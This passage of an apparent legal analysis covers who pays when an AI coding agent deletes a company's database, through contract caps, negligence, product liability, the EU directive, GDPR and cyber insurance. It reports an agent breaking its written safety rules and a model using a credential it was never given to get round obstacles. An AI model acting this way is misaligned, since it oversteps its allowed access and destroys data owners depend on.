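To recover any amount up to the cap, the company would first have to prove that the vendor had broken a promise in the contract or had been negligent, and that this had caused the deletion.

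The exclusions apply before the cap. In the example, the $200,000 in lost sales is the easiest loss to exclude, but excluding it doesn't change the result if the vendor owes the $150,000 spent on restoring the data, because that sum alone is more than six times the cap. The exclusion of lost data is more dangerous because it can exclude the restoration costs too.

Anthropic's commercial terms exclude liability for indirect losses, "including" lost data. The company could argue that this covers lost data only when the loss is indirect, and that deleting a database is a direct loss. Cursor's business terms rule out that argument by excluding lost data "whether direct or indirect". The company would then have to rely on the $250,000 in customer credits. Anysphere would call those a consequential loss, and if it won that argument, the company would recover nothing.

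Gross negligence by the vendor would change the result under some contracts. A vendor might be grossly negligent if, for example, it knew its approval requests often failed to appear and kept selling the product without a warning. The estimates below follow the contracts' wording and assume that the company has proved its case. For Cursor, they count restoration costs as lost data.

| Contract | Ordinary negligence by the vendor | Gross negligence by the vendor |
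|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, business | Up to $24,000 | Up to $24,000, unless the law overrides the cap |
| OpenAI, business | Up to $24,000 | Up to $600,000 |
| Cursor, business | $0 to $24,000 | $0 to $250,000 |

OpenAI's terms remove both the liability cap and the exclusion of indirect losses in cases of gross negligence. Cursor's terms remove only the cap, so the company still could not recover its lost sales.

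A dispute may cost too much to be worth pursuing even for $24,000, so a company with a good claim might reasonably settle for a refund. Anthropic's commercial terms require arbitration for most disputes, in San Francisco or, for customers in the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area, in Dublin. Cursor's business customers must sue in one of two Texas counties, within two years for state-law claims and one year for federal claims.

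### From the employer to the model developer

When the company buys Cursor, it has a contract with Anysphere. Anysphere has separate contracts with the developers of the models Cursor uses. The company is not a party to those contracts, so it usually has no contractual claim against the model developers.

OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) shows how little influence customers have over these arrangements. On August 28, OpenAI announced that it would wind down its contract to supply models to Cursor and proposed November 12 as the end date. Cursor's customers could lose access to those models even if they had paid for a year.

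Some model developers expressly rule out a contract with the end customer. SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI, sells businesses access to the Grok models. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), dated October 27, allow a tool vendor to build a product on the models but give the vendor's customers no direct contract with SpaceXSI. The vendor must also bind those customers to terms that protect SpaceXSI at least as well as SpaceXSI's own terms do.

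A company in this position could still sue the model developer in tort. If the model came from SpaceXSI, the tool vendor would have to cover the claim, because the vendor indemnifies SpaceXSI against claims by the vendor's customers over products that use the model. The vendor's liability cap with the company would not limit that indemnity, so a successful tort claim could cost the vendor more than a direct claim by the company would.

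Cursor's business contract extends its liability cap to Anysphere's affiliates, naming SpaceXAI, and makes the group share a single cap, so the customer could not collect $24,000 from Anysphere and another $24,000 from an affiliate. Outside model developers have less protection. The contract disclaims warranties on their behalf, but only affiliates have the right to enforce its limits. If Cursor had been running a Claude model, Anthropic could not easily rely on the cap.

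The company has a contract with the model developer if that developer also sells the tool, as with Claude Code. It may also have one if it uses its own API key, a code that gives software access to the developer's model, in another vendor's tool. Anthropic's commercial terms govern its API keys, so a company that used one this way would have contracts with both Anthropic and the tool's vendor, each with its own liability cap.

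The company has a separate contract with its cloud host. Amazon's standard agreement for AWS has long made customers responsible for activity under their accounts and for backing up their own content. It also bases its liability cap on what the customer paid for the service that caused the liability, so a large hosting bill would not raise the cap on a claim about Kiro. Vercel, another cloud host, has updated its terms to clarify shared responsibility when AI acts on a customer's account, including third-party AI tools the customer has connected. This matters because hosts such as Railway usually treat a valid token as the customer's consent.

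### Personal subscriptions at work

Anthropic applies its consumer terms to Claude Code on the Free, Pro and Max plans, and its commercial terms to the Team and Enterprise plans and to use through the API. If the developer in variant D had used a Pro plan, the contract would normally be between the developer and Anthropic.

The developer had no actual authority to bind the company to that contract, because the company had banned the subscription. A company's conduct can also bind it by leading the other side to believe that the employee has authority, but Anthropic sold the plan to an individual and had no reason to think it was dealing with a company.

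The company could still become bound by accepting the contract afterwards. If a manager learned about the subscription, approved the developer's expense claim for it and let the work continue, a court might find that the company had ratified the agreement. Employers therefore take a risk when they reimburse forbidden tools without objecting.

If the developer's plan cost $20 a month, six months' fees would be $120, or 0.02% of the $600,000 loss. The developer probably could not claim that loss from Anthropic anyway, since the company suffered it. The user also promises to have every permission needed to connect other services and to take actions through the software, and the developer probably broke that promise by connecting a banned tool to the company's systems.

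The indemnity is a larger risk. It covers losses "arising out of or related to" the user's access to the service, so if the hotel sued Anthropic, Anthropic could ask the developer to pay its damages and legal fees. Enforcing the indemnity against someone who earns $8,000 a month would make little commercial sense, and no AI company appears to have publicly enforced such a clause against an employee.

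The company may be in a better position against Anthropic than if it had bought the tool itself. It did not agree to the consumer terms, so the liability cap in those terms should not limit its claim. But it would have to sue in tort, and Anthropic could argue that the developer caused the loss by disobeying the company. American courts sometimes hold a company to a contract it never signed if it deliberately took the benefits, but the argument for doing so is weak when the company had banned the tool.

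The answer is less clear for Cursor. Under Anysphere's *Terms of Service*, which apply to customers who sign up online, a company's business contract governs anyone who uses Cursor for work there. That could bring a personal subscription under the company's contract and its cap. But the business contract covers only users whom the company has authorised and bought access for, and the company had done neither for the developer in variant D. A court would have to choose between the two documents, and the company has the better argument because it did not agree to the personal terms.

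If the developer opened a personal Claude account with a work email address, Anthropic may link it to the employer's enterprise account. An administrator may then be able to see the sessions, which could give the company evidence it would otherwise have to request from the developer.

OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* cover services for individuals, while separate terms govern its business products. The Europe terms include an addendum for people who use a personal plan for business. It caps OpenAI's liability at 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater, according to ConductAtlas' *Business Use Addendum*.

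### When the limits fail

Courts generally enforce liability caps between businesses, with some limits. California law governs Anthropic's commercial terms for most customers outside Europe. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the California Supreme Court held that a contract cannot cap damages for wilful injury to another's person or property. The parties may still limit damages for a breach of contract that violates no separate legal duty. An accidental deletion is very unlikely to count as wilful injury by the vendor.

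Whether the cap would hold in a case of gross negligence is less settled. In 2007 the same court refused to enforce a release that would have excused a city for gross negligence after a child with disabilities drowned at its summer camp. The company could argue that the policy behind that decision should also override Anthropic's cap, which has no exception for gross negligence. Anthropic would reply that a cap agreed between two businesses is different from a parent giving up all claims over a child's safety.

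Under the UK's Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a business that uses its own standard terms can limit its liability for breach of contract only if the limit is reasonable. The same test applies to a limit on liability for negligence that causes financial loss. When the contract caps liability at a fixed sum, courts consider the vendor's resources and whether it could have bought insurance.

In *St Albans v ICL* (1996), a software error led a council to overestimate its population and lose about £1.3 million. The contract capped the supplier's liability at £100,000, about 8% of the loss, but the supplier had £50 million of insurance, and the courts found the cap unreasonable. A cap of $24,000 on a loss of $600,000 would cover only 4%. Five years later, the Court of Appeal upheld a software supplier's limits in *Watford Electronics v Sanderson* because experienced businesses of similar bargaining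 power had negotiated the contract. A customer that had to accept a vendor's terms with a click would be closer to the council on that point.

But many British customers may not be able to rely on the Act. Anthropic's commercial terms apply Irish law to customers in the UK, and Cursor's business terms apply Texas law unless the customer's own national law forbids it. The Act can override a choice of foreign law if the main purpose of that choice was to avoid the Act. That would be difficult to prove against Anthropic because its European company is Irish.

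German law is stricter. A vendor cannot exclude liability for intentional harm in advance, and courts generally reject standard terms that exclude or limit liability for gross negligence, even between businesses. If the vendor breaches an essential duty through ordinary negligence, it may limit its liability to the foreseeable loss typical of such a contract, but no further. If a clause goes too far, a court normally strikes it out instead of reducing it to what the law allows.

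If German law applied, a cap like Anthropic's could therefore be void even in a case of ordinary negligence, because it has no exception for gross negligence. The vendor could then owe the full $600,000, minus a reduction for the company's own fault, such as failing to keep a backup. Anthropic's choice of Irish law would usually prevent this for a German business. The German rules matter more if the company buys from a local reseller under a German contract.

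Consumers have more protection, and German law treats an employee who buys something for their job as a consumer, because its definition excludes only people who buy for self-employed work. A German developer in variant D might therefore be able to challenge the indemnity and the $100 minimum cap, even though they used the subscription at work.

### Marketing that promises more than the contract

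Vendors often advertise protections that their contracts do not guarantee. For example, Cursor advertised guardrails against destructive commands before the deletion at PocketOS, but its business terms disclaim any promise that the service will be secure or free of errors.

Those terms also contain an entire-agreement clause, under which the written contract replaces earlier statements. In *Italian Cowboy Partners v. Prudential* (2011), the Texas Supreme Court held that a standard clause of this kind does not prevent a claim that one party lied to obtain the deal. The company would have to prove that it relied on the vendor's statement and that the vendor either knew the statement was false or made it recklessly. English law makes this easier, because a vendor can be liable for a false statement without fraud unless it had reasonable grounds to believe the statement.

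The documentation may be more useful to the company than the vendor's advertising. Anysphere and OpenAI both promise business customers that the service will broadly match its documentation. If Cursor's documentation described a mode that blocked certain commands, and a bug let them through, the company could claim breach of contract without proving that Anysphere had been dishonest or careless. Vendors can change their documentation online, so the company should save the version that applied on the day of the deletion. The liability cap and exclusions would still apply.

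SpaceXSI makes a similar promise, but it does not cover failures that result from the model's output. If the company breaks the promise, the customer's only remedy is a repair, a workaround or a refund for the unused part of the subscription.

### What large customers can negotiate

A large customer can often change the standard terms in its order form, the document that records what it is buying. Under Cursor's business contract, the order form takes priority over the standard text. Several changes would help after a deletion:

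- a higher cap for lost or damaged data, often a multiple of the yearly fees;
- a clause that treats the cost of restoring data as a direct loss;
- an exception for gross negligence that lifts the exclusions as well as the cap;
- a promise that named safeguards, such as approval before deletion, will work as described;
- a duty to preserve session records after an incident.

Even a generous cap of five times the yearly fees would cover only $120,000, or 20% of the loss in the example, and the company would bear the rest. Few vendors would cover the whole loss for $24,000 a year, particularly when they cannot see how the customer has set up its permissions and backups.

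Negotiation may also change other parts of the contract before it changes who is responsible. OpenAI's agreement for US government buyers has a fuller promise not to train models on their data than the public version does, but it still makes the customer solely responsible for all use of the outputs.

Under their standard terms, Anthropic, OpenAI, Cursor and SpaceXSI do not accept general liability for what a coding agent does. Vendors have become more explicit about leaving that risk with their customers. In June 2025, Cursor added a clause under which users bear all risks of relying on its suggestions (Schneider, 2025, *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts*). OpenAI's terms now make the customer responsible for overseeing agentic features.

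## Negligence and product liability claims against vendors and developers

The company usually has no contract with the model developer, and the hotel that lost its bookings has none with the developer or the tool vendor. A claimant without a contract has to sue in tort to recover anything. In the United States, that means proving either negligence or a defect in the product.

### The four parts of a negligence claim

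A claimant has to prove duty, breach, causation and damage.

A duty is a legal requirement to take care not to cause a particular claimant a particular kind of harm. A company that sells software able to delete databases can foresee that a customer may lose one. Courts are more reluctant to impose a duty to protect strangers from financial loss.

Breach means taking less care than a reasonable company would. Judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Omitting a precaution is careless if its burden is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss.

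Suppose a tool vendor has 20,000 business customers, and each year one in 10,000 of them loses a database at a cost of $600,000. The expected loss is $1.2 million a year, so a safeguard that costs $300,000 a year is worth having if it prevents more than a quarter of the deletions. In Anthropic's test, people refused only 13.6% of plainly dangerous commands. At that rate, a confirmation request would save about $163,000 a year. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. A check that blocked the same share of deletions would save $1,068,000 a year. On these figures, a vendor could reasonably omit the confirmation request but not the automated check.

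Real cases are harder to assess because outsiders rarely know a product's accident rate, and a check that also blocks legitimate work has drawbacks that don't appear in the vendor's accounts.

The same percentages matter for causation, because the claimant must show that the precaution would probably have prevented the deletion. If the company complains that the coding agent never asked for confirmation, the vendor can reply that the developer would probably have clicked "approve" anyway. The company would do better to argue that the vendor should have added an automated check or a delay. The vendor may also blame a mistake by the company or the developer, but if that mistake was foreseeable, it usually reduces the vendor's share of the fault without ending its liability. In California, AB 316 also prevents the vendor from arguing that the software acted autonomously.

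Finally, the damage must be of a kind that negligence law compensates. Many claims over a deleted database are likely to fail here.

### The economic loss rule

Under the economic loss rule, American courts generally reject tort claims for purely financial losses, meaning losses that do not result from an injury or from damage to the claimant's property. One reason is that businesses can divide such risks by contract. Another is that financial losses spread widely, so one careless act could make a defendant liable to thousands of strangers.

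The Supreme Court applied the economic loss rule to defective products in *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), which concerned faulty turbines on oil tankers. The turbines had damaged only themselves, so the companies operating the ships had no product liability claim. The rule does not bar claims for damage to other property.

A claim can fail even when the claimant has no contract with the defendant. In *Hou-Tex v. Landmark Graphics* (2000), an oil company drilled a dry well after its contractor relied on mapping software with a bug. A Texas appeals court rejected the oil company's claim against the software's maker, although the two had no contract. The company in the example would face the same objection if it sued the model developer.

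The hotel's position is no better. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court rejected claims by businesses that lost customers when a gas leak drove residents away. California makes an exception if the defendant's work was meant to benefit the claimant in particular, but that is unlikely to apply here because a tool vendor probably doesn't know of this hotel.

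The company's best answer is that the data the coding agent destroyed was its property. American courts have not consistently treated data as property. New York's highest court held in *Thyroff v. Nationwide* (2007) that a claim for conversion, which means wrongfully taking or withholding someone's property, can cover electronic records. That supports the company, although conversion requires an intentional act. A federal appeals court, however, applied the economic loss rule in *Rockport Pharmacy v. Digital Simplistics* (1995) against a pharmacy that had lost stored data when its computer system failed.

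If the database is property, the company can claim the $150,000 it spent on restoring the data, and it has a good argument for the $200,000 in lost sales, because they followed from damage to property. If the database is not property, the whole $600,000 is a purely financial loss. The argument for treating data as property seems stronger when a coding agent deletes a database that existed before the company bought the tool than when a system loses the records it was bought to store. In the second case, the system has mainly failed to do its job, which is a matter for contract law.

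English law is less favourable to the company. In *Your Response v Datateam* (2014), the Court of Appeal held that nobody can physically possess an electronic database, so a contractor could not keep one as security for unpaid bills. German courts have treated the deletion of files as damage to the drive that held them. That helps a company with its own servers, but cloud customers do not own the drives that hold their files.

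### Whether a coding agent is a defective product

American product liability law developed for physical goods, and courts have long distinguished goods from information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the Ninth Circuit rejected claims by two people who became seriously ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. The judges did not consider the book's contents a product, but they suggested that software might be one.

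A federal court in Florida took that step for a chatbot in May 2025. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had used the Character.AI app. The judge allowed product liability claims about the app's design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. This was an early trial court ruling, and no appeals court reviewed it because the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. The case involved a death, so the economic loss rule did not block the claims.

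The distinction between design and expression fits coding agents quite well. Bad advice about how to delete a database is like the advice in the mushroom book, but if the agent runs the deletion itself, the complaint is about what the product did.

Many states treat a design as defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk and omitting that alternative made the product unreasonably dangerous. The company could point to three features of a coding agent.

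The first is that no effective step separates the model's proposal from a permanent deletion. Alternatives include an automated check, a preview of what the command would delete, or a block on deletions outside a folder the user has chosen. A vendor can reply that a command's effects are often not apparent from its text, as with "reset.sh" in variant A.

A claim is more promising when it concerns written safety rules that the product does not enforce. A vendor may instruct the model never to run destructive commands. The model usually follows this text instruction, but if it proposes such a command anyway, the surrounding software will still run it. The coding agent at PocketOS broke its written rules in this way. A rule in the software itself can block a recognised command every time. A vendor that advertises written rules as guardrails, while knowing that the model sometimes ignores them,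 would struggle to defend the design.

Unsafe defaults could also be a defect, because the vendor chooses them and many users never change them. But Anthropic's comparison of auto mode with manual approval suggests that a default with fewer approval prompts is not always more dangerous.

A failure-to-warn claim concerns missing or inadequate information. Vendors' manuals already contain general warnings, and the risk to databases is well known, so a claim is stronger if it concerns a specific risk that users would not notice, for example that a "don't ask again" rule for Python also permits deletions. If the vendor disclosed this on the button, it would have a much better defence.

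### "The user configured the access"

The vendor's most likely defence is that it did not grant the agent's access. Amazon made this argument about Kiro when it blamed misconfigured access controls. In court, a vendor could use it to deny that its product caused the loss or to reduce its share of the fault.

It works best in variant B, where the employer chose both the role and the settings. But a manufacturer generally has to allow for foreseeable misuse, and Anthropic's own figures on bypassed permission checks show that such use is common.

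The argument is weaker in variant A, because the developer's role permitted the deletion but did not make the approval request any clearer. The defence is more complicated in variant D, because the company had banned the tool and did not choose its settings. The vendor would blame the developer for disobeying the ban, and a court might attribute that disobedience to the company.

In variant C, nobody configured this access for the coding agent, although leaving the token in a file was careless.

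### Dividing the fault in variant C

The tool vendor could have required approval before the coding agent used a new credential. This is probably the strongest criticism of the vendor, because the product can detect a token from an unrelated file without identifying which database is valuable.

The model developer trained a model that looks for ways around obstacles. After the incidents of 2026, the developer could not easily claim that this behaviour was unforeseeable. The company suing would still have to show that different training would probably have prevented this deletion, which is hard because the model's behaviour varies between sessions. American courts also tend to limit the liability of a company that supplies a sound component for someone else's product. The developer would argue that the tool vendor decided what the model could access.

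The cloud host issued a token with more power than its purpose required and deleted the data immediately. It can reply that it acted on a valid request, as many hosts do, but this defense is weaker if it already offered an undo period on its website, as Railway did.

The percentages below are only an illustration of how a jury might divide the fault. The calculation assumes that the economic loss rule does not block the claim.

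| Party | Main criticism | Share of fault | Share of $600,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | Left the token in a file; had no separate backup | 40% | $240,000 |
| Tool vendor | Let the coding agent use a credential it had not been given | 25% | $150,000 |
| Cloud host | Broad token and immediate deletion | 25% | $150,000 |
| Model developer | Model's tendency to work around obstacles | 10% | $60,000 |

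The company would bear $240,000 and could claim at most $360,000 from the others. A liability cap of $24,000 would reduce the tool vendor's payment by more than four-fifths, and the host's contract probably has a cap too. The model developer may have no contract with the company and so no cap. In California, each defendant can be liable for the whole of a financial loss except the claimant's own share, so the party with the smallest share of the fault could face a claim for the full $360,000. In Texas, a defendant with 10% of the responsibility would normally owe only its own share, $60,000.

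If one company both trained the model and sold the tool, it would have 35% of the fault and could not blame a supplier.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

From December 9, 2026, the EU will have much clearer rules on defective software. The European Parliament and Council's *On liability for defective products and repealing Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (2024), or the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness. It treats software as a product, whether it runs on a laptop or in the cloud, and the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. It does not treat information, or source code by itself, as a product.

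Vaughan (2026), in *Agent Liability and Insurance*, goes too far in telling software teams that a company whose AI product causes damage will be liable even if it was not negligent. Only natural persons (human beings) have a right to compensation, so the company in the example cannot claim any of its $600,000, and a hotel run by a limited company cannot claim either.

A sole trader who owns a small hotel is a natural person, but the claim would still fail because the Directive covers the destruction of data only if the data is not used for professional purposes. The Directive is stricter about data than about physical property, so it covers a laptop used for both work and private life but not a file used for both. Purely financial loss does not create a claim either.

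Suppose instead that the production database also held family photos uploaded by customers. A customer who lost photos could claim the recovery cost from the tool vendor, but if a free backup existed, there would usually be no financial loss to compensate. The contract could not limit this claim. The company's carelessness with the token would not reduce it either, because only the fault of the customer, or of someone the customer is responsible for, can do that.

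The customer could also sue the model developer if its model was a defective component of the coding agent, and each manufacturer could owe the full amount. The developer would have a defence if it proved that the agent's design, not the model, had caused the defect.

#### Proving the defect

A product is defective if it does not provide the safety the public is entitled to expect. Foreseeable use includes some mistakes, and the Directive's preamble gives the example of a machine operator who stops concentrating. A developer answering a coding agent's sixtieth approval request could easily lose concentration in the same way. According to the preamble, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour.

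The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the law makes this considerably easier. Once the claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and it must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. If proof remains excessively difficult because of technical complexity, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut these presumptions.

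The company gets none of this help, so it has to rely on its contract or on national rules about fault. The UK, which is outside the EU, also excludes business property from its main product liability statute, the Consumer Protection Act 1987.

#### Start date and national laws

The Directive applies to products placed on the market after December 8, 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that the original text said December 9, but a correction moved the date one day earlier. Products placed on the market before then stay under the 1985 directive. For a coding agent that changes every week, an ordinary update does not change the date it was placed on the market, but an update that changes its purpose or performance in an unforeseen way and increases the risk can make it a new product.

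Member states have to write the rules into national law. Reed Smith found in the summer of 2026 that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany has since finished too. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that the German parliament passed the law on October 8 and the government published it on October 27, and that Austria still had only a ministry's draft on December 4. Other countries may also have finished since the summer.

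The delay matters because a private claimant generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a company. In a country without a new law, the customer who lost the photos would have to sue under the old law, which courts would interpret in line with the Directive as far as the old law's wording allowed. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, expects that even in Germany, courts will have to work out when a software error justifies compensation.

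The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, might have helped businesses more. It would have made it easier for both companies and individuals to obtain evidence and prove causation in claims based on fault. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

### Bills in the US Congress

The *AI LEAD Act*, a U.S. Senate bill by Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley, would let claimants sue AI developers under federal law for careless design, inadequate warnings or a broken promise about the product. Developers would also be liable, without proof of carelessness, for a product that was defective and unreasonably dangerous.

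Several provisions would fit the invented incident. The definition of "harm" includes financial injury, so the parties could avoid much of the argument about whether data is property. The definition of a system's design includes "unexpected skills or behaviors", so a developer could not easily claim that a strange decision by the model was separate from its design. Contract terms that unreasonably limit liability would be unenforceable.

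But the company would probably still have no claim. Although the bill's headings refer to harm to a "business or consumer", its enforcement section allows only government lawyers, individuals and groups of individuals to sue. The sponsors' announcement, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*, emphasises protecting children, which may explain the focus on individuals. The hotel's owner might be able to sue if the loss was personal. The company, as a business that uses the tool, would generally be liable under the bill only if it had substantially modified or intentionally misused the tool, or if the developer could not be made to pay.

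The law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* notes that the bill would also cover harm that occurred before its enactment, which raises questions of fairness. The bill may never become law. The senators introduced it on September 29, 2025, and it was still in committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's tracking page, *AI LEAD Act*. It will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

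The SAFE AI Act is only a discussion draft. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. In variant C, this could help a supplier whose database the coding agent entered with a stray token, but the company that chose and used the agent might not count as a third party.

### Who could have prevented the deletion most cheaply

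An economic argument underlies these disputes. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that liability should fall on whoever can avoid an accident at the lowest cost. That party then has a reason to take the precaution, and society spends less overall on accidents and their prevention.

The employee is rarely the party best placed to prevent or pay for the damage. Reading one clear warning takes almost no effort, but reading every request carefully would use up much of the time the tool saves. An employee also can't redesign the product or pay for a large loss.

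The employer is a much better candidate because it knows which databases matter, it can remove old tokens, and a separate backup would protect it against staff mistakes as well as software errors. In variant B, it could have prevented the deletion by leaving the approvals on.

A tool vendor can protect thousands of customers with one change, whereas each employer has to find and fix its own mistakes. But the vendor can't tell which of a customer's systems are expendable, so its precautions will sometimes block useful work. The model developer can protect even more users, but retraining a model costs more than changing a tool, and the result is uncertain.

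In variant C, the cloud host may well be the party that could prevent the loss at the lowest cost. It can delay a deletion for 48 hours without understanding the coding agent's task, and the same delay protects customers from their own typing errors. The delay would not help, however, if the coding agent connected to the database and emptied it from inside.

*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) gives a reason not to rely on the tool's provider alone for precautions. In its economic model, a user, the provider of an AI agent and a platform each decide how much to invest. The provider spends too little on safety when others bear part of the harm, because it gains only part of the benefit of that spending. The model concerns access to online platforms, not lost databases, but the same incentive exists when the vendor's liability is capped at $24,000.

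Calabresi's test is hard to apply when several parties could each have prevented the accident. In variant C, the deletion would not have happened if the company had removed the token, if the host had limited it, or if the coding agent had asked before using it. Each of these precautions would have taken little effort, and a court has no reliable way to rank them. If it made only the host liable, the others would have less reason to be careful. Some precautions also depend on others, since a 48-hour delay is useless if nobody at the company notices the deletion in time.

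Under negligence law, a court examines each party's care separately instead of ranking the parties, so several can share the fault. The economic test of who could have prevented a loss most cheaply is still useful if a court applies it to each part of the loss. The host may have been able to prevent the deletion most cheaply, but a backup would have avoided most of the $150,000 restoration bill, and the company was best placed to keep one.

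## Customers' claims, data protection duties and insurance

The largest part of the company's loss, the $250,000 in customer credits, comes from promises in its own contracts.

### Service credits and contract damages

Companies that sell online services often promise that the service will be available for a minimum share of each month. If it isn't, customers receive a service credit, which is deducted from a later bill.

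Suppose 500 customers each pay $1,000 a month, and their contracts promise a credit of half a month's fee if the service is down for more than 36 hours in a month. The deletion takes the service offline for 48 hours. Each customer receives a $500 credit, for a total of $250,000.

Contracts often make credits the only remedy for downtime. A customer whose records are permanently lost could argue that losing data is a different breach and claim damages as well. If the company's liability cap limited each customer to 12 months' fees, one customer could recover at most $12,000, but 500 customers could together recover up to $6 million. The hotel, which bought the service through a reseller, could ask the reseller for compensation under their contract, and the reseller could then claim against the company.

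A company can't answer these claims by blaming the AI, because liability for breach of contract in American and English law generally does not depend on fault. A company that promised a working service has broken its promise whether a coding agent, an employee or a failed disk caused the outage. Many contracts have a force majeure clause, which excuses a party when an event outside its control prevents performance. A tool that the company chose and connected to its own systems is hardly outside its control, and neither is a developer who ignores a ban.

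The company can contest a claim more easily if it promised only to take reasonable care of customers' data. A customer would then have to show that the company had been careless, for example by keeping no separate backup. German law presumes that a party that breaks a contract was at fault unless it proves otherwise, so the company could try to show that it had chosen and supervised the coding agent properly.

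### Data protection duties after a deletion

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) adds duties if the database held personal data, meaning information about identifiable people. It applies to companies established in the EU and to many that offer services to people there.

Article 4(12) of the GDPR defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the destruction, loss, alteration, or unauthorised disclosure of personal data, or unauthorised access to it. The destruction can be accidental, so a deletion can qualify even if no hacker was involved and no outsider saw the data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, also counts an unplanned temporary loss of access as a breach.

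The company's duties depend on its role. A controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on a controller's behalf. The hotel is the controller of its guests' bookings, and the company is probably a processor. For its own customers' contact details, the company is the controller. After a breach:

1. A processor must tell the controller without undue delay.
2. The controller must tell the regulator, where feasible within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless it is unlikely to put people's rights at risk (Article 33).
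3. If the risk to people is high, the controller must usually tell them too.
4. The controller must keep a record of every breach, including those it does not report.

A record might be enough if the company restored the bookings within an hour, but the clinic would almost certainly have to report a permanent loss of its appointments. Weekends count towards the 72 hours. The PocketOS deletion happened on a Friday, so if the GDPR had applied, the deadline would have fallen on the Monday, the day after Railway restored the data.

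Article 32 requires both controllers and processors to keep data secure in a way that suits the risk, and it mentions the ability to restore data promptly after an incident. A regulator can fine a company up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for inadequate security. In a 2023 case about a hacked Bulgarian tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that a breach does not by itself prove that security was inadequate. But the controller has to prove that its security was adequate. That would be difficult in variant B, where the employer allowed an administrator role without requiring approvals.

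People can claim compensation under Article 82 if they prove actual harm, financial or otherwise, such as the cost of another room when the hotel has no record of their booking. A company can avoid liability by proving that it was not in any way responsible for the event. In a 2024 case about juris, a German legal publisher that kept sending advertising to a lawyer who had objected, the Court of Justice held that juris could not escape liability merely by blaming someone under its authority who had ignored its instructions. So in variant D, the ban on personal subscriptions would not by itself defeat a guest's claim.

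#### When the employee is responsible for the data

An employee who handles data for the employer is normally neither a controller nor a processor, but one who uses the data for private purposes can become a controller and be fined personally. In 2019 the regulator in Baden-Württemberg fined a police officer €1,400 for using official databases to get a chance acquaintance's phone number from her licence plate.

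The developer in variant D chose a forbidden tool but used it for the company's work, so the company's role probably stays the same. That would change if the developer had also copied customer records to test a private project.

Variant D may involve a separate breach that restoring the database would not undo. If the coding agent sent guests' records to the tool vendor's servers, the company disclosed personal data to a vendor it had no data processing contract with.

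California's breach notification law is much narrower than the GDPR. It applies when an unauthorised person has acquired, or probably has acquired, certain kinds of personal data. A coding agent that only deletes records doesn't disclose them to anyone, so the same deletion could require a report within 72 hours in Germany and none in California.

### Cyber insurance

Insurance can pay for a loss without proof that a vendor or an employee was at fault. Cyber policies usually cover both the company's own losses and claims by others, but they differ in what has to happen before the insurer pays.

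Many cyber insurance policies pay only if there was a security failure or unauthorised access. The law firm Morgan Lewis's *When a Cyber Loss Has No Conventional Hacker* (2026) points out that a coding agent may start with valid credentials and permission to be in the system. An accident it causes may therefore not qualify. The main cover in Hiscox's *Cyber Coverage Part* (2019) applies only to a data breach, a security failure or an extortion threat. The Oregon State Bar Professional Liability Fund, which insures lawyers, pays for business interruption only after a security breach.

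Other policies cover accidents. Chubb's *Cyber Enterprise Risk Management Version 2.2* (2022), a UK policy, covers the destruction of data through "Human Error". Its definition includes three kinds of mistake that fit the example surprisingly well:

- an "inappropriate single intervention", such as the click in variant A;
- an error in setting parameters, such as switching off approvals in variant B;
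- the choice of the program used, as in variant D.

In variant C, the company could rely instead on the policy's cover for unauthorised access, which extends to employees who exceed their authority. An insurer could reply that human error must be the sole and direct cause of the loss, and that the model's choice of command was another cause. The policy covers mistakes by the company's staff if the database is on a system that the company leases or operates, but if it is on a shared system that a cloud host operates, only the host's mistakes count as human error.

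American forms also vary in which causes of loss they cover. Corvus Insurance covers lost data after an "Administrative Error". Beazley's *Policy wording and guidance* covers lost income after an unplanned "system failure", but covers the cost of recovering data only after a security breach. Beazley's *BBR 5.0 enhancements and clarifications* describes a newer form that also covers data recovery costs after a system failure. The older wording defines "data" as data that is subject to regular backups, so a company that kept no backups might have no cover for restoring its data.

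Breaking a rule can even help the company's claim, because Beazley's definition of unauthorised use includes using a computer system "in an unauthorized manner". The company could argue that running a banned tool in variant D meets this definition, but it would also have to show that its computer security had failed to prevent that use.

#### How much a cyber policy would pay

Suppose the company has a policy that covers accidents, lost income and data recovery. The policy has a 12-hour waiting period, during which the insurer pays nothing for lost income, and a $25,000 excess, which the company pays.

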